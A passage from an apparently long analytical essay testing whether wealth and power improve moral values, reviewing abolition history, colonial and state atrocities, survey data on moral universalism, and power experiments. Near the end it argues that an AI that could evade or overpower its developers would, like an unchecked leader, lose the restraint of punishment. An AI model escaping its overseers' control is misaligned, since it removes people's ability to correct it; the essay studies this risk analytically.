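Historians disagree about why Britain did this, and their answers have different implications for premise 3. In *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), Eric Williams argued that economic change drove both abolition and emancipation. In his account, slavery had helped to finance British industry, but the sugar colonies declined after American independence, and manufacturers who wanted free trade no longer needed the planters' protected market. If Williams is right, Britain ended slavery because it was no longer profitable. Its rulers' values need not have improved, and they might have gone back to slavery if it had become profitable again.

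Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that the slave economy was still thriving when Parliament banned the trade, so Britain acted against its economic interest. His *Antislavery Debates* (2011) notes that Williams had relied mainly on a 1928 book about the planters' decline. It also cites Joseph Inikori, who defends Williams but describes trade with the slave-based Atlantic economies as the most dynamic part of English overseas trade up to 1850. Selwyn Carrington and David Ryden still disagree with Drescher, and Carrington has called *Econocide* "one of the most polemical books" since *The Wealth of Nations*.

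Brown also thinks slavery was economically strong, and he knows of no slave traders or slaveholding societies that chose on their own to stop. The political scientists Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimated in 1999 that suppressing other countries' slave trade cost Britain about 1.8 percent of its national income a year for sixty years. This is good evidence that moral conviction can prevail over economic interest, but much weaker evidence that wealth or power produced the conviction.

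The historian Thomas Haskell argued that long-distance trade and contracts taught people to think about the remote effects of their actions, until they felt responsible for suffering that had once seemed beyond their reach. The Dutch are a problem for this theory. They had been among the most commercial people in Europe since the seventeenth century, yet they never had a mass antislavery movement like Britain's and kept slavery in their Caribbean colonies until 1863.

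The philosopher William MacAskill draws on Brown's research in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) to argue that slavery might have survived. In a passage that *Reclaiming Moral Capital* quotes, he says abolition was at least arguably "significantly contingent". Brown thinks, more specifically, that the unlikely step was creating a movement. Once campaigners were contesting slavery in every generation, some law against it became far more likely. He also says that nobody can prove what would have happened without them. If Brown and MacAskill are right, another society could have become as rich and powerful as Britain and kept its slaves.

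Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)* objects that MacAskill credits moral change with ending slavery and leaves out revolution, war and the payments to slave owners. This criticism is fair. Slaves in Haiti freed themselves by force in a revolution that began in 1791, and American slavery ended in a war that killed more than 600,000 soldiers. Southern planters knew the moral arguments well and were among the richest people in the country, but few gave up their slaves.

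Economic interest alone therefore does not explain British abolition, but most of the people who acted on conviction owned no slaves. Sauer, following the economist Tyler Cowen, makes the related point that richer societies face fewer painful trade-offs and can therefore respect more rights. This is a plausible way for wealth to improve conduct, and it gives premise 3 some support. But wealth may improve conduct only by reducing the sacrifice that decency requires, in which case people would behave worse again if that sacrifice grew.

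### Conquest and mass killing by states

After abolishing slavery, Britain continued to conquer peoples who could not resist it. Lecky, from whom Singer took the image of the expanding circle, counted England's crusade against slavery among the "three or four perfectly virtuous pages" in the history of nations. HistPhil's *New Works in the Field* (2023) quotes the line as a product of Victorian self-regard. Three decades after Lecky wrote that line, an Anglo-Egyptian army with machine guns and modern artillery killed about 10,000 men in a few hours at Omdurman in Sudan and lost fewer than fifty.

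Opposition to slavery became a justification for conquest. King Leopold II of Belgium presented his takeover of the Congo as a campaign against slave traders. His agents took hostages to make villagers collect rubber, and killed many who refused. The population may have fallen by millions, though nobody counted it at the time. In what is now Namibia, German troops and the camps they ran killed more than half of the Herero people between 1904 and 1908.

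Twentieth-century governments also used their power against their own citizens. Germany in 1933 was one of the most educated and scientifically advanced countries in the world. In 1935 its Nuremberg Laws deprived Jews of citizenship, and it went on to murder about six million Jews from across Europe. German doctors also helped kill disabled patients. In China, Mao's policies caused a famine that killed between 15 and 45 million people, according to most estimates. The Khmer Rouge killed or starved perhaps a fifth of Cambodia's population in under four years.

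These cases matter more for premise 3 than one would expect from their number, because plantation owners, colonial armies and totalitarian police had overwhelming power over others, which few people have ever held, and many of them used it terribly.

An imbalance of power does not always lead to abuse. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and did not use them to conquer anyone. European governments gave up most of their colonies in the thirty years after 1945, when their weapons were better than ever, although they first fought brutal wars in Algeria, Kenya and elsewhere. Young children have gained a great deal of legal protection even though they cannot resist anybody. The very strong have shown restraint in some cases and committed atrocities in others, so history supports no general rule that strength improves people.

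### Gwern's narrowing circle

Whether the circle grew also depends on which groups one looks at. In *The Narrowing Circle*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern argues that people who believe in an expanding circle count the groups that gained and exclude by definition the ones that lost. His main example is the gods. In Herodotus, a messenger reports that the god Pan complained to him of being neglected by Athens, and the Athenians make amends. Today even believers rarely let a sacred place stop a profitable building project.

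The dead have lost standing too. Many ancient families made offerings to their ancestors, but few people today can name their great-grandparents. Europeans ground up Egyptian mummies to make paint. William of Wykeham founded New College, Oxford, in 1379 largely so that its chaplains and choristers would pray for his soul. By the time Richard Dawkins, a fellow there, wrote about it, the college had cut these prayers to two a year. English common law also forbids wills and trusts that run forever.

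Other groups have gained and lost legal protection. An early Roman law ordered fathers to kill deformed newborns, and later emperors banned infanticide. Christians condemned infanticide from the start, but their views on abortion hardened only gradually, and many countries have since legalised abortion. The use of judicial torture also rose and fell. Parts of northern Europe used little of it before the Romans arrived, much more under Roman rule, less afterwards, and more again when medieval states revived Roman law. Gwern doubts that modern prisons are much better. The US Justice Department estimated that 216,000 people suffered sexual abuse in detention in 2008, while earlier official tallies had included only 935 confirmed cases.

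He finds the evidence about future generations too weak to say whether concern for them has grown or shrunk. He concludes that extending the story of ever wider concern much beyond the past five centuries requires cherry-picking, and he suggests calling the moral circle "shifting".

One reply is that people changed their minds about facts, not about whom they valued. An atheist ignores Pan because he thinks there are no gods, which doesn't mean he thinks gods' interests are unimportant. Gwern anticipates this reply and quotes C. S. Lewis, who said that it is no moral advance to stop executing witches once you no longer believe in them. But if ceasing to care about gods does not count as a moral loss, then ending the witch hunts should not count as a moral gain, though Pinker lists it among the achievements of the Humanitarian Revolution.

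*The Moral Circle is not a Circle*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, largely accepts Gwern's observations, but a reader replied that they are irrelevant. The reader argues that people cared about gods, graves and sacred animals for reasons other than their ability to feel, so losing that concern is not evidence against a trend towards including all sentient beings. This fits Singer's view that the circle should stop at beings with feelings. However, the argument uses a modern moral standard to decide which losses count, which is what Gwern complains about.

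Sauer accepts that the moral circle has shrunk in places and thinks that this was often good. Germany abolished the legal privileges of its nobility in 1919, and courts no longer put pigs on trial. Sauer also once spent a weekend with friends and children in a former church, and believes the building gave people more pleasure then than it ever had when it was holy. He admits that some contractions are unjustified, and that we need independent moral reasons to tell good changes from bad ones. If so, the size of the circle cannot by itself measure moral progress.

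Sauer also claims that people rarely withdraw moral status without good reason. He does not regard the dehumanization of minorities as a counterexample, because it usually portrays them as vicious or disgusting enemies, not as morally neutral. This account fits Nazi propaganda well but not the owners of the *Zong*, who seem to have felt no particular hatred for the people they insured as cargo.

None of these replies applies to prisoners, who certainly exist and can suffer, or to farmed animals, which have stayed outside the moral circle as the world has grown richer. People now slaughter more than 80 billion land animals each year, roughly ten times as many as in the early 1960s.

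### What a law can show

A law may reveal little about the public's values. Most British people still supported hanging when Parliament suspended it in 1965, and most French people wanted to keep the guillotine when France abolished the death penalty in 1981. Surveys are a better guide to what ordinary people care about. Governments can also pass laws they don't intend to obey. The Soviet constitution of 1936 promised citizens freedom of speech and protection from arbitrary arrest, but the secret police shot about 680,000 people in the following two years.

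Even when lawmakers are sincere, a change in the law may reflect new circumstances rather than new values. European courts had long used torture because the rules of evidence required a confession or two eyewitnesses to convict someone of a serious crime. The legal historian John Langbein argued that judges gained other ways to punish suspects on weaker evidence, so their need for torture declined long before reformers abolished it. Gwern makes a similar point about treason. The United States has not executed anyone for it in decades, but no traitor today could hand the country to an invader. When Americans felt threatened after 2001, their interrogators waterboarded prisoners, although the United States had punished Japanese soldiers for the same practice after the Second World War.

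Laws are better evidence of who counts when their supporters have to give something up. *The Moral Circle is not a Circle* distinguishes how people act from whom they think matters. After the American Revolution, the northern states could have phased out slavery for economic reasons while still defending it in the South. The post takes northerners' growing belief that slavery was wrong everywhere as the sign that their moral circle had widened. Britain's sixty years of naval patrols against the slave trade are stronger evidence of the same kind, because the British public paid for them and the main beneficiaries were Africans.

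Sauer argues that moral progress happens in institutions, not in individual minds. He thinks laws and customs store what earlier generations learned, so people can behave better than their ancestors without being better people. If he is right, the legal record is good evidence of real progress but poor evidence of what someone would do if no institution could restrain them. In Belgium, Leopold II had to work with a parliament, and he signed laws that limited child labour and gave many more men the vote. In the same years, he ruled the Congo as his private possession with no parliament to answer to, and his agents there held women hostage until their husbands brought in enough rubber.

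## Surveys and experiments on wealth, power and concern for others

Surveys, unlike laws, record what ordinary people say they care about, and let researchers compare rich countries with poor ones. In experiments, psychologists and economists give someone power over other people for an hour and record what the person does with it. Both kinds of study bear on premise 3, the claim that growing wealth or power gives people better values.

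### Three ways to measure concern

The best-known comparison between countries supports the premise. Since 1981, researchers for the World Values Survey have asked people in about a hundred countries many of the same questions. In *Modernization, Cultural Change, and Democracy* (2005), Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel combined five of the answers into a measure of "self-expression values". People score high if they rank free speech and a say in government above order and stable prices, describe themselves as happy, think homosexuality can be justified, have signed a petition or might sign one, and believe that most people can be trusted.

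Richer countries score much higher on this measure, with Sweden and the Netherlands near the top. History also affects scores. Former communist countries score lower than their incomes would predict, and Latin American countries score higher. In *Modernization, Cultural Change, and the Persistence of Traditional Values* (2000), Inglehart and Wayne Baker found that wealth still predicted a country's values after controlling for religious and communist heritage.

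However, only the item on homosexuality concerns a group that most societies used to persecute. Happiness and signing petitions have little to do with concern for others. Someone could be happy, sign petitions and accept homosexuality, yet feel no concern for hungry people in other countries.

In *Universalism*, Cappelen, Enke and Tungodden (2025) measured concern for strangers more directly by adding questions to the 2020 Gallup World Poll, which reached representative samples in 60 countries, about 64,000 people in total. Respondents imagined having to give away $1,000, or a comparable sum in local currency, to two people with the same standard of living. One was someone close to them, such as a relative, friend or neighbour, and the other was a random stranger from their country. In another question, they divided the money between a compatriot and someone from anywhere in the world.

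Moral universalism is the degree to which people give strangers the same weight as those close to them, and the division of the money reveals that weight. Suppose each extra dollar helps a recipient less than the one before, in the way economists usually model with a logarithm. If the respondent gives weight α_G to the closer person and α_S to the stranger, the best share for the closer person is

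α_G / (α_G + α_S).

On average, respondents gave the more distant person 37 percent of the money. That person's weight was therefore about 0.59 (37/63) of the closer person's. The share ranged from about 26 percent in China, India and Israel (a weight of 0.35) to 46 percent in Ethiopia (a weight of 0.85). About a quarter of respondents always split the money equally.

*Moral expansiveness* (Crimston, Bain and colleagues, 2016) describes a survey in which participants sort 30 beings, including a family member, a foreigner, a murderer, a chimpanzee, a fish and a tree, into four zones of moral concern. The inner circle is for those whose welfare the participant feels personally responsible for. Each being placed there earns three points, and each one placed outside the moral boundary earns none, so totals run from 0 to 90. The first sample, 117 Americans recruited online, averaged 44. They placed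 family and friends highest and villains lowest, below plants.

Kirkland, Crimston and colleagues (2023), in *Moral expansiveness around the world*, gave the same task to 6,665 people, mostly students, at 41 universities. The average score was 46. They also tested whether national income predicted the score.

| Measure | Link with national income | Held constant |
|---|---|---|
| Self-expression values | Strongly positive | Religious and communist heritage |
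| Universalism, all questions | Correlation of −0.24 | Nothing |
| Universalism towards strangers at home | Correlation of −0.43 | Nothing |
| Universalism towards foreigners | Correlation of −0.01 | Nothing |
| Moral expansiveness | −0.56 points, with a 95 percent interval from −2.26 to 1.14 | Prosperity, democracy and homicide, plus age, sex, politics and social status |

Richer societies do not score higher on either of the two most direct measures of moral concern. The overall correlation between income and universalism narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance, and income accounts for only about 6 percent of the variation between countries. If anything, people in richer countries favour those close to them slightly more. Within countries, too, people in the top 40 percent by income are a little less universalist than their compatriots, though this gap is smaller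 than the gap of about two percentage points between men and women.

The result for moral expansiveness is less informative than it seems. Kirkland and her colleagues controlled for general prosperity, democracy and crime, which all vary closely with income. They therefore tested whether a rich country scores higher than a lower-income country that is equally prosperous, democratic and safe. If wealth widens the moral circle by making life safer, these controls would hide that effect. The samples are also more alike than the populations, because university students in poor countries are among the better-off.

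The Gallup samples do not have that problem, but universalism measures only the ratio between two weights. A society in which people became twice as generous to everyone would get the same score. The money was also hypothetical. Cappelen and colleagues checked the answers against a question about whether respondents had helped a stranger in the past month. Within countries, people who split the money equally were about 6 percentage points more likely to say they had than people who gave strangers nothing. This gap was almost the same in richer and poorer countries, which suggests the questions worked about equally well in both.

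### Education, trust and democracy

In Western Europe, the United States and Australia, college graduates are more universalist than people without degrees, as Singer's account of the escalator of reason would lead one to expect. In low- and middle-income countries, graduates tend to be less universalist, and in other rich countries, such as Japan and South Korea, education makes no clear difference. So education by itself does not seem to widen the moral circle, unless Western universities teach something that others do not.

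Trust predicts concern for others better than wealth does. Among countries with similar incomes, those where people are more universalist have a smaller gap between trust in familiar people and trust in outsiders, with a correlation of −0.64. Kirkland and colleagues found that students who trusted most people had wider moral circles than less trusting students in the same country. They say the same holds between countries, but their estimate for countries is close to zero.

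Some evidence also suggests that democracy makes people more universalist. Cappelen and his colleagues compared people of different ages in the same country, since a Spaniard born in 1940 spent decades under dictatorship and one born in 1985 spent none. After controlling for age and country, they found that people who had lived under democracy for longer were more universalist. Migrants from more democratic countries were also more universalist than other migrants in the same host country.

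This comes closer to showing a cause than anything in the table, but it depends on a correction to the data. In 11 percent of the decisions, respondents gave more to the stranger than to the closer person. The economists had good reason to think many of these respondents had misunderstood the question, so they reversed the answers of those who consistently gave the stranger more. Without this correction, the result for democracy is no longer significant, while nearly all the other results barely change.

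Neither survey can show whether the moral circle has grown, because nobody asked the same questions a century ago. Younger people are more universalist in almost every country. This may be because their generation is more generous or because people narrow their concern as they age, and only repeated surveys could separate the two explanations. Differences between countries account for just 8 percent of the variation in universalism and 4 percent in moral expansiveness, so people who share the same laws and average income evidently differ a great deal in whom they care about.

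### Cooperation over time

Economic games provide a longer record of how people actually treat strangers. In a typical public goods game, each player receives some money and decides how much to put into a common pot. The experimenter increases the pot and divides it equally among the players. If there are four players and the pot doubles, each dollar contributed gains the group a dollar but returns only 50 cents to the contributor, so a selfish player contributes nothing.

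*Did Cooperation Among Strangers Decline in the United States?* (Yuan, Spadaro and colleagues, 2022) pooled 511 American studies from 1956 to 2017, with more than 63,000 participants. Cooperation rose slightly over the period, although many people had predicted a decline as Americans joined fewer clubs and more of them lived alone. It rose along with national wealth, urbanization and income inequality, but almost anything that grew steadily after 1956 would show the same pattern. Most participants were students who played games for small sums in a laboratory.

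China became rich much faster. *The changes in cooperation among strangers in China* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2024) combined 254 studies from 1999 to 2019 and found that cooperation among young Chinese adults also rose, by more than in the United States and over a much shorter period, as one would expect if wealth made people more cooperative. Yet Chinese respondents were among the least universalist in the Gallup survey. The two results are compatible, because people can contribute to a common pot in an experiment without caring about strangers as much as relatives.

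If wealth had a large effect, rich societies should also cooperate more than poor ones. *Cross-Cultural Variation in Cooperation*, by Spadaro, Graf and colleagues, compared 1,506 studies from 70 societies and tested 17 hypotheses about institutions, religion, trust and other influences. After adjusting for differences in how researchers ran the games, it found that cooperation hardly varied between societies. Wealth may still have contributed to the rise in the United States and China, but it cannot be a strong influence everywhere.

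A field experiment seems to contradict this. In *Civic Honesty Around the Globe* (2019), Alain Cohn and colleagues had assistants hand in more than 17,000 supposedly lost wallets at banks, hotels, post offices and similar places in 40 countries. Most employees in Switzerland and Scandinavia emailed the owner, but only a minority did in China and Morocco. In 2023 another team repeated the experiment in China, checked what happened to the wallets, and found that most employees had kept them safe for the owner without sending an email. So part of the apparent gap in honesty was a difference in how people return lost property.

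### The belief that people are getting worse

The rise in cooperation would surprise most people. *The illusion of moral decline* (Mastroianni and Gilbert, 2023) covers 177 questions that pollsters had asked Americans since 1949 about whether morality was changing. A majority saw a decline on 84 percent of them, and this belief was as common in the 1950s as in the 2010s. Results from 59 other countries were similar.

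To test the belief, the two psychologists looked at survey questions about people's current experience, such as whether they were treated with respect all day yesterday or had recently carried a stranger's shopping. They found 107 questions that pollsters had repeated at least ten years apart, with about 4.5 million respondents between 1965 and 2020. If kindness had been declining over those 55 years, fewer people should have reported it, but the answers showed no overall decline.

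Such answers could hide a change, including an improvement, if people's standards shift. A black customer in Alabama in 1965 and one today might both say that a shopkeeper treated them with respect, but mean very different things. Answers to some other repeated questions have not stayed level. In the General Social Survey, a long-running American poll, the share who think most people can be trusted fell from 46 percent in 1972 to 34 percent in 2018, although the country became much richer.

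When pollsters asked about particular groups, about 59 percent of Americans said the treatment of African Americans had improved, and roughly half said the same of disabled people and gay people. The legal standing of these groups rose over the same decades. The surveys are therefore consistent with a wider moral circle, but they provide little evidence that people became kinder in everyday life.

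### Giving people power

Everyone in a country can become richer without anyone gaining power over the others. Experiments on power instead vary how much one person can do to another without the other's consent.

The psychologist Dacher Keltner has argued since the early 2000s that power makes people pursue rewards more freely and pay less attention to how others react. In an unpublished 1998 study, he and a colleague put students in groups of three and randomly appointed one as leader. When an experimenter brought a plate of cookies, the leaders were more likely than the others to take a second one, and they ate with their mouths open. In *The Power Paradox* (2016), Keltner argues that people usually gain power by looking after others' interests, and then lose the habits that helped them gain it.

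In *Power and Perspectives Not Taken* (2006), Adam Galinsky and colleagues asked 57 students to write about a time when they had power over someone or when someone had power over them. The students then drew a capital E on their foreheads. A third of those who wrote about having power drew it so that it looked right to themselves and backwards to an observer, compared with 12 percent of the others, a difference of only a few students. Researchers in the Many Labs 3 project repeated the experiment in 2016 with a far larger sample at about twenty universities and found no effect.

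The failure casts doubt on the method as well as the finding, because many studies in this field try to create a feeling of power by having people write about a memory. *Does Power Corrupt or Enable?* (2012), by Katherine DeCelles and colleagues, used this method to test whether power affects everyone in the same way. The researchers first measured moral identity, or how much being caring, fair and honest matters to a person. Then 102 students wrote about either a time when they had power or an ordinary day. Afterwards, each could take up to ten points from a shared pool of 500. More points improved a student's chance of winning $100, but the pool would run out if everyone took too many.

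Students who had written about an ordinary day took about 6.5 points, whether their moral identity was weak or strong. After writing about power, those with a weak moral identity took about 7.5 and those with a strong one about 5.5. In a separate survey of 173 working adults, power was also linked to cheating an employer mainly among people with a weak moral identity. If these findings are right, power lets people act on values they already have, and it makes people with a strong moral identity behave better.

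If it held, this would be the most hopeful result for the argument about AI, because it would then be enough to train good values before a system becomes powerful. But the study's 102 participants were divided between two conditions and spread over a range of moral identities, so each average depends on few people. The result has no well-known large replication, and it relies on the same kind of writing task that failed in Galinsky's case.

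Samuel Bendahan and colleagues (2015), in *Leader Corruption Depends on Power and Testosterone*, gave participants real power instead. Leaders decided how much money they and their followers would receive, and could either benefit the group or increase their own pay while reducing the group's total. Bendahan's team varied how many followers and options each leader had. Among 478 participants, leaders were more likely to enrich themselves at the group's expense when they had more of either.

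A second experiment followed 240 people over repeated rounds. Leaders who scored high on a test of honesty behaved better at the start, but as the rounds went on, powerful leaders became more corrupt whether or not they had scored high on honesty. Corruption was highest among powerful leaders with high testosterone.

These results are hard to reconcile with those of DeCelles, but they deserve more weight because the samples were larger and the money was real. The effect of testosterone still needs independent replication. The two teams also measured character differently. Moral identity is about how much a person wants to be good, whereas a personality test of honesty mostly measures how the person usually behaves, which depends on who is watching.

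Neither experiment shows that power changed anyone's values. A leader who takes the selfish option may always have wanted to but never had the chance. The decline over repeated rounds suggests a change in values, but leaders may also have needed a few rounds to notice that nobody would stop them.

### Rich and poor individuals

Paul Piff and colleagues (2012), in *Higher Social Class Predicts Increased Unethical Behavior*, reported seven studies in which richer people behaved worse. In one, observers watched 274 cars at a crossroads near San Francisco. About 30 percent of drivers in the most expensive cars cut off another vehicle, compared with under 10 percent in the cheapest. In a laboratory experiment, 129 students compared themselves with either the richest or the poorest people in the country. Those who compared themselves with the poorest, and so felt relatively privileged, took about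 twice as many sweets as the others from a jar meant for children.

The psychologist Gregory Francis objected that the results were too consistently positive. Studies this small should sometimes miss a real effect, yet all seven succeeded. This suggests that some unsuccessful results went unreported.

Larger studies have produced different results. In *A Large Scale Test of the Effect of Social Class on Prosocial Behavior* (2015), Martin Korndörfer, Boris Egloff and Stefan Schmukle used representative surveys from Germany, the United States and other countries, some with tens of thousands of respondents. Higher-class people were more likely to give to charity and to volunteer, and gave a larger share of their income. In an economic game they were also more trusting and more trustworthy. Stefan Trautmann and colleagues (2013) had already found with Dutch data that the link between class and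 behaviour depends on the kind of behaviour and on whether class is measured by wealth, education or occupation. Two preregistered attempts in 2020 to replicate an earlier experiment by Piff, in which poorer people had been more generous, found no such difference.

A rich person may behave better or worse than a poor one because the same choice is a bigger sacrifice for one than for the other. James Andreoni, Nikos Nikiforakis and Jan Stoop designed an experiment to address this problem in *Higher Socioeconomic Status Does Not Predict Decreased Prosocial Behavior in a Field Experiment* (2021). They delivered letters to 360 rich and poor households in a Dutch city, with each letter addressed to someone else. The envelopes were thin enough to show their contents, either a banknote or a payment card that only the addressee could use. The households did not know they were in a study.

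Rich households passed the letters on about twice as often as poor ones. That rules out the idea that the rich are generally more selfish, at least in this city and for this kind of task. But in an earlier version of the paper, the three economists also estimated how much of the gap came from circumstances. Twenty euros matter more to a family short of money, and people under financial strain have less attention to spare for someone else's mail. Once the economists allowed for both, the difference in concern for others disappeared, and they concluded that the main difference between the rich and the poor was that the rich had more money.

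### Shared wealth and unchecked power

The envelope experiment suggests how a society can grow kinder with wealth while people with unchecked power behave badly. Suppose somebody can take a thing that is worth g to them and whose loss costs the victim h. They give the victim's loss a weight w, which is 0 if they don't care at all and 1 if they care as much as about themselves. They also face a chance p of a punishment that would cost them F. They will leave the thing alone if

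wh + pF > g.

The numbers in the table are invented. In every case the victim loses 20 and the taker weights this loss at 0.1, so concern for the victim counts for 2.

| Situation | Gain from taking | Concern for the victim | Expected punishment | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor society with courts | 10 | 2 | 6 | Takes it |
| Rich society with courts | 5 | 2 | 6 | Leaves it |
| Rich society, nobody able to punish | 5 | 2 | 0 | Takes it |

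Wealth makes the gain from theft less important, because a stolen coat is worth little to someone who owns three. With punishment in place, theft disappears in the rich society, even though people there care about each other no more than people in the poor one do. An observer comparing the two societies might wrongly conclude that people had learned to care about each other. Without punishment, people in the rich society would still steal, because they give the victim's loss a weight of 0.1 and would refrain only if that weight were above 0.25.

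This is one possible explanation, and others allow wealth to change values as well. The rise in self-expression values fits those theories, as does British voters' willingness to pay to suppress the slave trade. But the Gallup questions come closest to measuring the weight w, and people in richer countries do not give strangers more weight. The evidence therefore supports premise 3 better as a claim that wealth improves conduct than as a claim that wealth improves values.

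An AI system that its developers can inspect, retrain and switch off is in much the same position as a citizen of a rich society. One that could evade or overpower them would be more like an unchecked leader, such as those in Bendahan's game or King Leopold in the Congo, because the restraint p would be gone and only w would be left. Premise 4 is about systems that keep gaining power, so the experiments on power are the closer comparison, even though there is much more evidence on shared wealth.

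These experiments are still only a loose comparison for AI systems. They lasted minutes or hours, and the leaders wanted money, which a trained network may not want. A network also has no testosterone. If power corrupts humans through appetites that evolution gave them, an AI system might not have that weakness. But the calculation above does not assume that power corrupts. It gives the same result for any agent that wants something, no longer has to fear being stopped, and has too little concern for others for that concern to restrain it on its own.

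Shared wealth would be the better comparison if many AI systems of similar strength worked alongside people and each other, and none could ignore the rest.

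## Explanations of the trends and whether they would last

Most explanations historians and social scientists give for the declines in violence rely at least partly on incentives, not only on better values. Several of those incentives exist only while the parties are about equally strong or need something from each other.

### Kings, courts and self-control

In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes argued that people without a government attack each other largely out of fear. A farmer who suspects his neighbour of planning a raid does best to strike first. The neighbour can work this out, so he has a reason to strike even earlier. Two farmers who both prefer peace may therefore end up fighting. A ruler who reliably punishes attackers removes the reason for fear, so violence can fall without anyone becoming kinder.

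The sociologist Norbert Elias thought enforcement also changed people. In *The Civilizing Process* (1939), he described how kings took the use of force away from knights. Nobles then had to win favour at court, where tact helped them more than fighting did. Markets made each person depend on more people, which rewarded those who could plan ahead and keep their temper. Over generations, restraint became a habit that people followed even when nobody was watching.

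Eisner finds that homicide fell especially far among the elite, as one would expect if courtiers were the first to give up violence. Fights between men in public places also became rarer. But the age and sex of violent offenders hardly changed over several centuries, which suggests that people's impulses stayed much the same and they learned to control them. Spierenburg (2001), in *Violence and the civilizing process*, reported that many historians of violence regard Elias's theory as the only one that easily fits the long fall in homicide, though its reception in continental Europe was more mixed. A simple version of the theory, in which strong kings pacify their subjects, does not fit the Netherlands, where homicide fell early even though the country was a loose federation without a king for much of that time.

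Evidence from the Canadian prairies suggests that early law enforcement can have lasting effects. The economist Pascual Restrepo found that places far from the forts of the Mounties, the federal police, were more violent during the settlement of 1890 to 1920 and still are, although the police have covered the whole region for generations. In his article *Canada's History of Violence*, he reports that communities at least 62 miles from a former fort had 45 percent more homicides per head in 2014 than closer ones. The difference remains after he accounts for population size and urbanization.

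Restrepo also looked at people who had moved away. The abstract of his study, reprinted in *The Mounties, Hockey Violence, and the Origins of Peace* (2015), reports that professional hockey players born far from the forts play more violently than teammates born near them. Teammates have the same coach and face the same referees, so the players probably brought the difference with them. He also finds that strong policing displaced the violent customs that some immigrants had brought to the prairies.

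The police did not choose the sites of their forts at random, so places far from the forts may differ in other ways that matter. The study is also better evidence that violent habits last than that peaceful ones do, because the peaceful towns have always had police. And even if a player has learned not to hit people who can hit back, he may not have learned to care about people who are helpless.

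### Trade and the gains from conquest

Pinker argues that commerce reduces violence because a trading partner is worth more alive than dead. Sauer, drawing on the journalist Gregg Easterbrook, adds that better farming has reduced the need for land and so removed a common motive for war. The Nazis justified invading Poland and the Soviet Union as a search for living space, but a government today can feed more people by raising yields or importing grain.

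Germany could have imported grain in 1939 too, but a British blockade had left Germans hungry during the First World War, and Hitler did not want to depend on foreign food again. Cheap imports make conquest pointless only for governments that expect to be able to keep buying them.

Conquest may also be less profitable when a country's wealth lies in its people's skills. An invader who seizes farmland can collect the harvest, but one who seizes a software company gets little unless the programmers agree to work for him. The political scientist Peter Liberman disputed this in *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996), arguing that a sufficiently ruthless occupier can exploit a modern industrial economy, as Germany did in wartime France. Automation would strengthen his case, because a factory without workers would run equally well for whoever controlled it.

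Bruce Russett and John Oneal found in *Triangulating Peace* (2001) that countries which trade heavily with each other fight less often. But peace also encourages trade, so it is hard to tell how much of the link comes from trade reducing conflict. Britain and Germany went to war in 1914 even though they were among each other's best customers.

Trade gives people a reason to spare their trading partners, but not anyone else. European slave traders on the African coast dealt carefully with the local elites who sold them captives, because they needed those elites and could not easily defeat them. The captives had nothing to offer that the traders could not take by force.

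### Nuclear deterrence

The historian John Lewis Gaddis popularised the term "long peace" in a 1986 article and attributed much of that peace to nuclear weapons. If each side can destroy the other even after a surprise attack, neither can expect to gain from starting a war. Suppose a government sees only a 1 percent chance that its rival would retaliate, but expects retaliation to kill 100 million of its own citizens. The expected loss is a million lives, more than almost any territory could be worth to that government.

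Gaddis also credited spy satellites, which let each side count the other's missiles. He thought it also helped that the superpowers were far apart and hardly depended on each other economically, because this left them less to quarrel about. He therefore disagreed with those who expect trade to keep the peace.

The timing fits nuclear deterrence fairly well. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, and several of the statistical tests on war deaths show a change around 1950. But American and Chinese troops fought each other in Korea from late 1950, and Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982 although Britain had nuclear weapons. The political scientist John Mueller argued that the memory of the Second World War would have been enough to deter the great powers. Nuclear deterrence also cannot explain why Western European countries without nuclear weapons stopped preparing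 to fight each other.

Eighty years without a nuclear war do not prove that deterrence is safe. Even if it had a 1 percent chance of failing each year, it would have about a 45 percent chance (0.99^80) of lasting eighty years. Deterrence also depends on each side's ability to strike back. A government that found a way to destroy all its rival's missiles at once would lose its main reason for restraint, and deterrence would not have made it care more about the people on the other side.

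### Checks on rulers

A Hobbesian ruler who keeps his subjects from killing each other is free to kill them himself. The political scientist R. J. Rummel, who spent much of his career counting such killings, estimated in *Death by Government* (1994) that governments murdered almost 170 million people between 1900 and 1987, not counting deaths in battle. He attributed more than four fifths of these deaths to totalitarian governments and little more than 1 percent to democracies. He concluded that the more absolute a government's power is, the more people it kills.

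Rummel's totals are rough, because he often had to pick a figure from estimates that differed severalfold. He later raised the total to about 262 million, partly by counting the victims of Mao's famine and many more victims of colonial rule. The gap between totalitarian and democratic governments is too large for such errors to explain. However, totalitarian movements often came to power through war or revolution, which may also have contributed to the killing. Colonial rule is harder to classify, because several of the colonial powers had elected parliaments, but people in the colonies, unlike voters at home, could not remove a minister who mistreated them.

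Elections seem to make governments more careful about starting wars. Von Knebel (2026), in *Tearing at the Seams?*, reviews research on why democracies have won an unusually high share of their wars. One likely reason is that they choose their wars more cautiously, because opponents can argue against a war openly and a leader who loses one can expect to lose office. This gives leaders a reason to avoid reckless wars even if they care no more about foreign lives than a dictator does.

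If Rummel is right, the important thing about a ruler's power is whether anyone can take it away. That contradicts the hope that power by itself improves people, but a rich, technically advanced society could still become gentler as long as power inside it stays divided.

### Reasoning and literacy

Singer and Pinker both think that reasoning can widen people's concern for others. Sauer discusses a version of this idea by the philosophers Richmond Campbell and Victor Kumar, who think people intuitively notice that two cases are alike and then reason their way towards treating them alike. Their example is Jan Baalsrud, a Norwegian resistance fighter on the run from the Nazis. A mother in a remote village took him in after she realised that he was not essentially different from her own son. She would have wanted a stranger to protect her son, so consistency required her to protect Baalsrud.

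The philosopher Michael Huemer objects that logic alone cannot get anyone this far. Someone who thinks tribe membership matters morally can care about her own tribe and ignore everyone else without contradicting herself. To extend her concern to outsiders, she must also accept the premise that the difference between members and outsiders is morally irrelevant. Even when someone is inconsistent, logic does not determine how to resolve the inconsistency. The philosopher Guy Kahane points out that if your garden and mine are alike in every relevant way, I could treat them consistently either by starting to mow your lawn or by no longer mowing my own.

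Huemer believes people can see some moral truths by rational intuition. If so, any good enough reasoner might come to see them, whether weak or powerful. Sauer does not believe in such independent moral facts, so he has to explain the missing premise another way.

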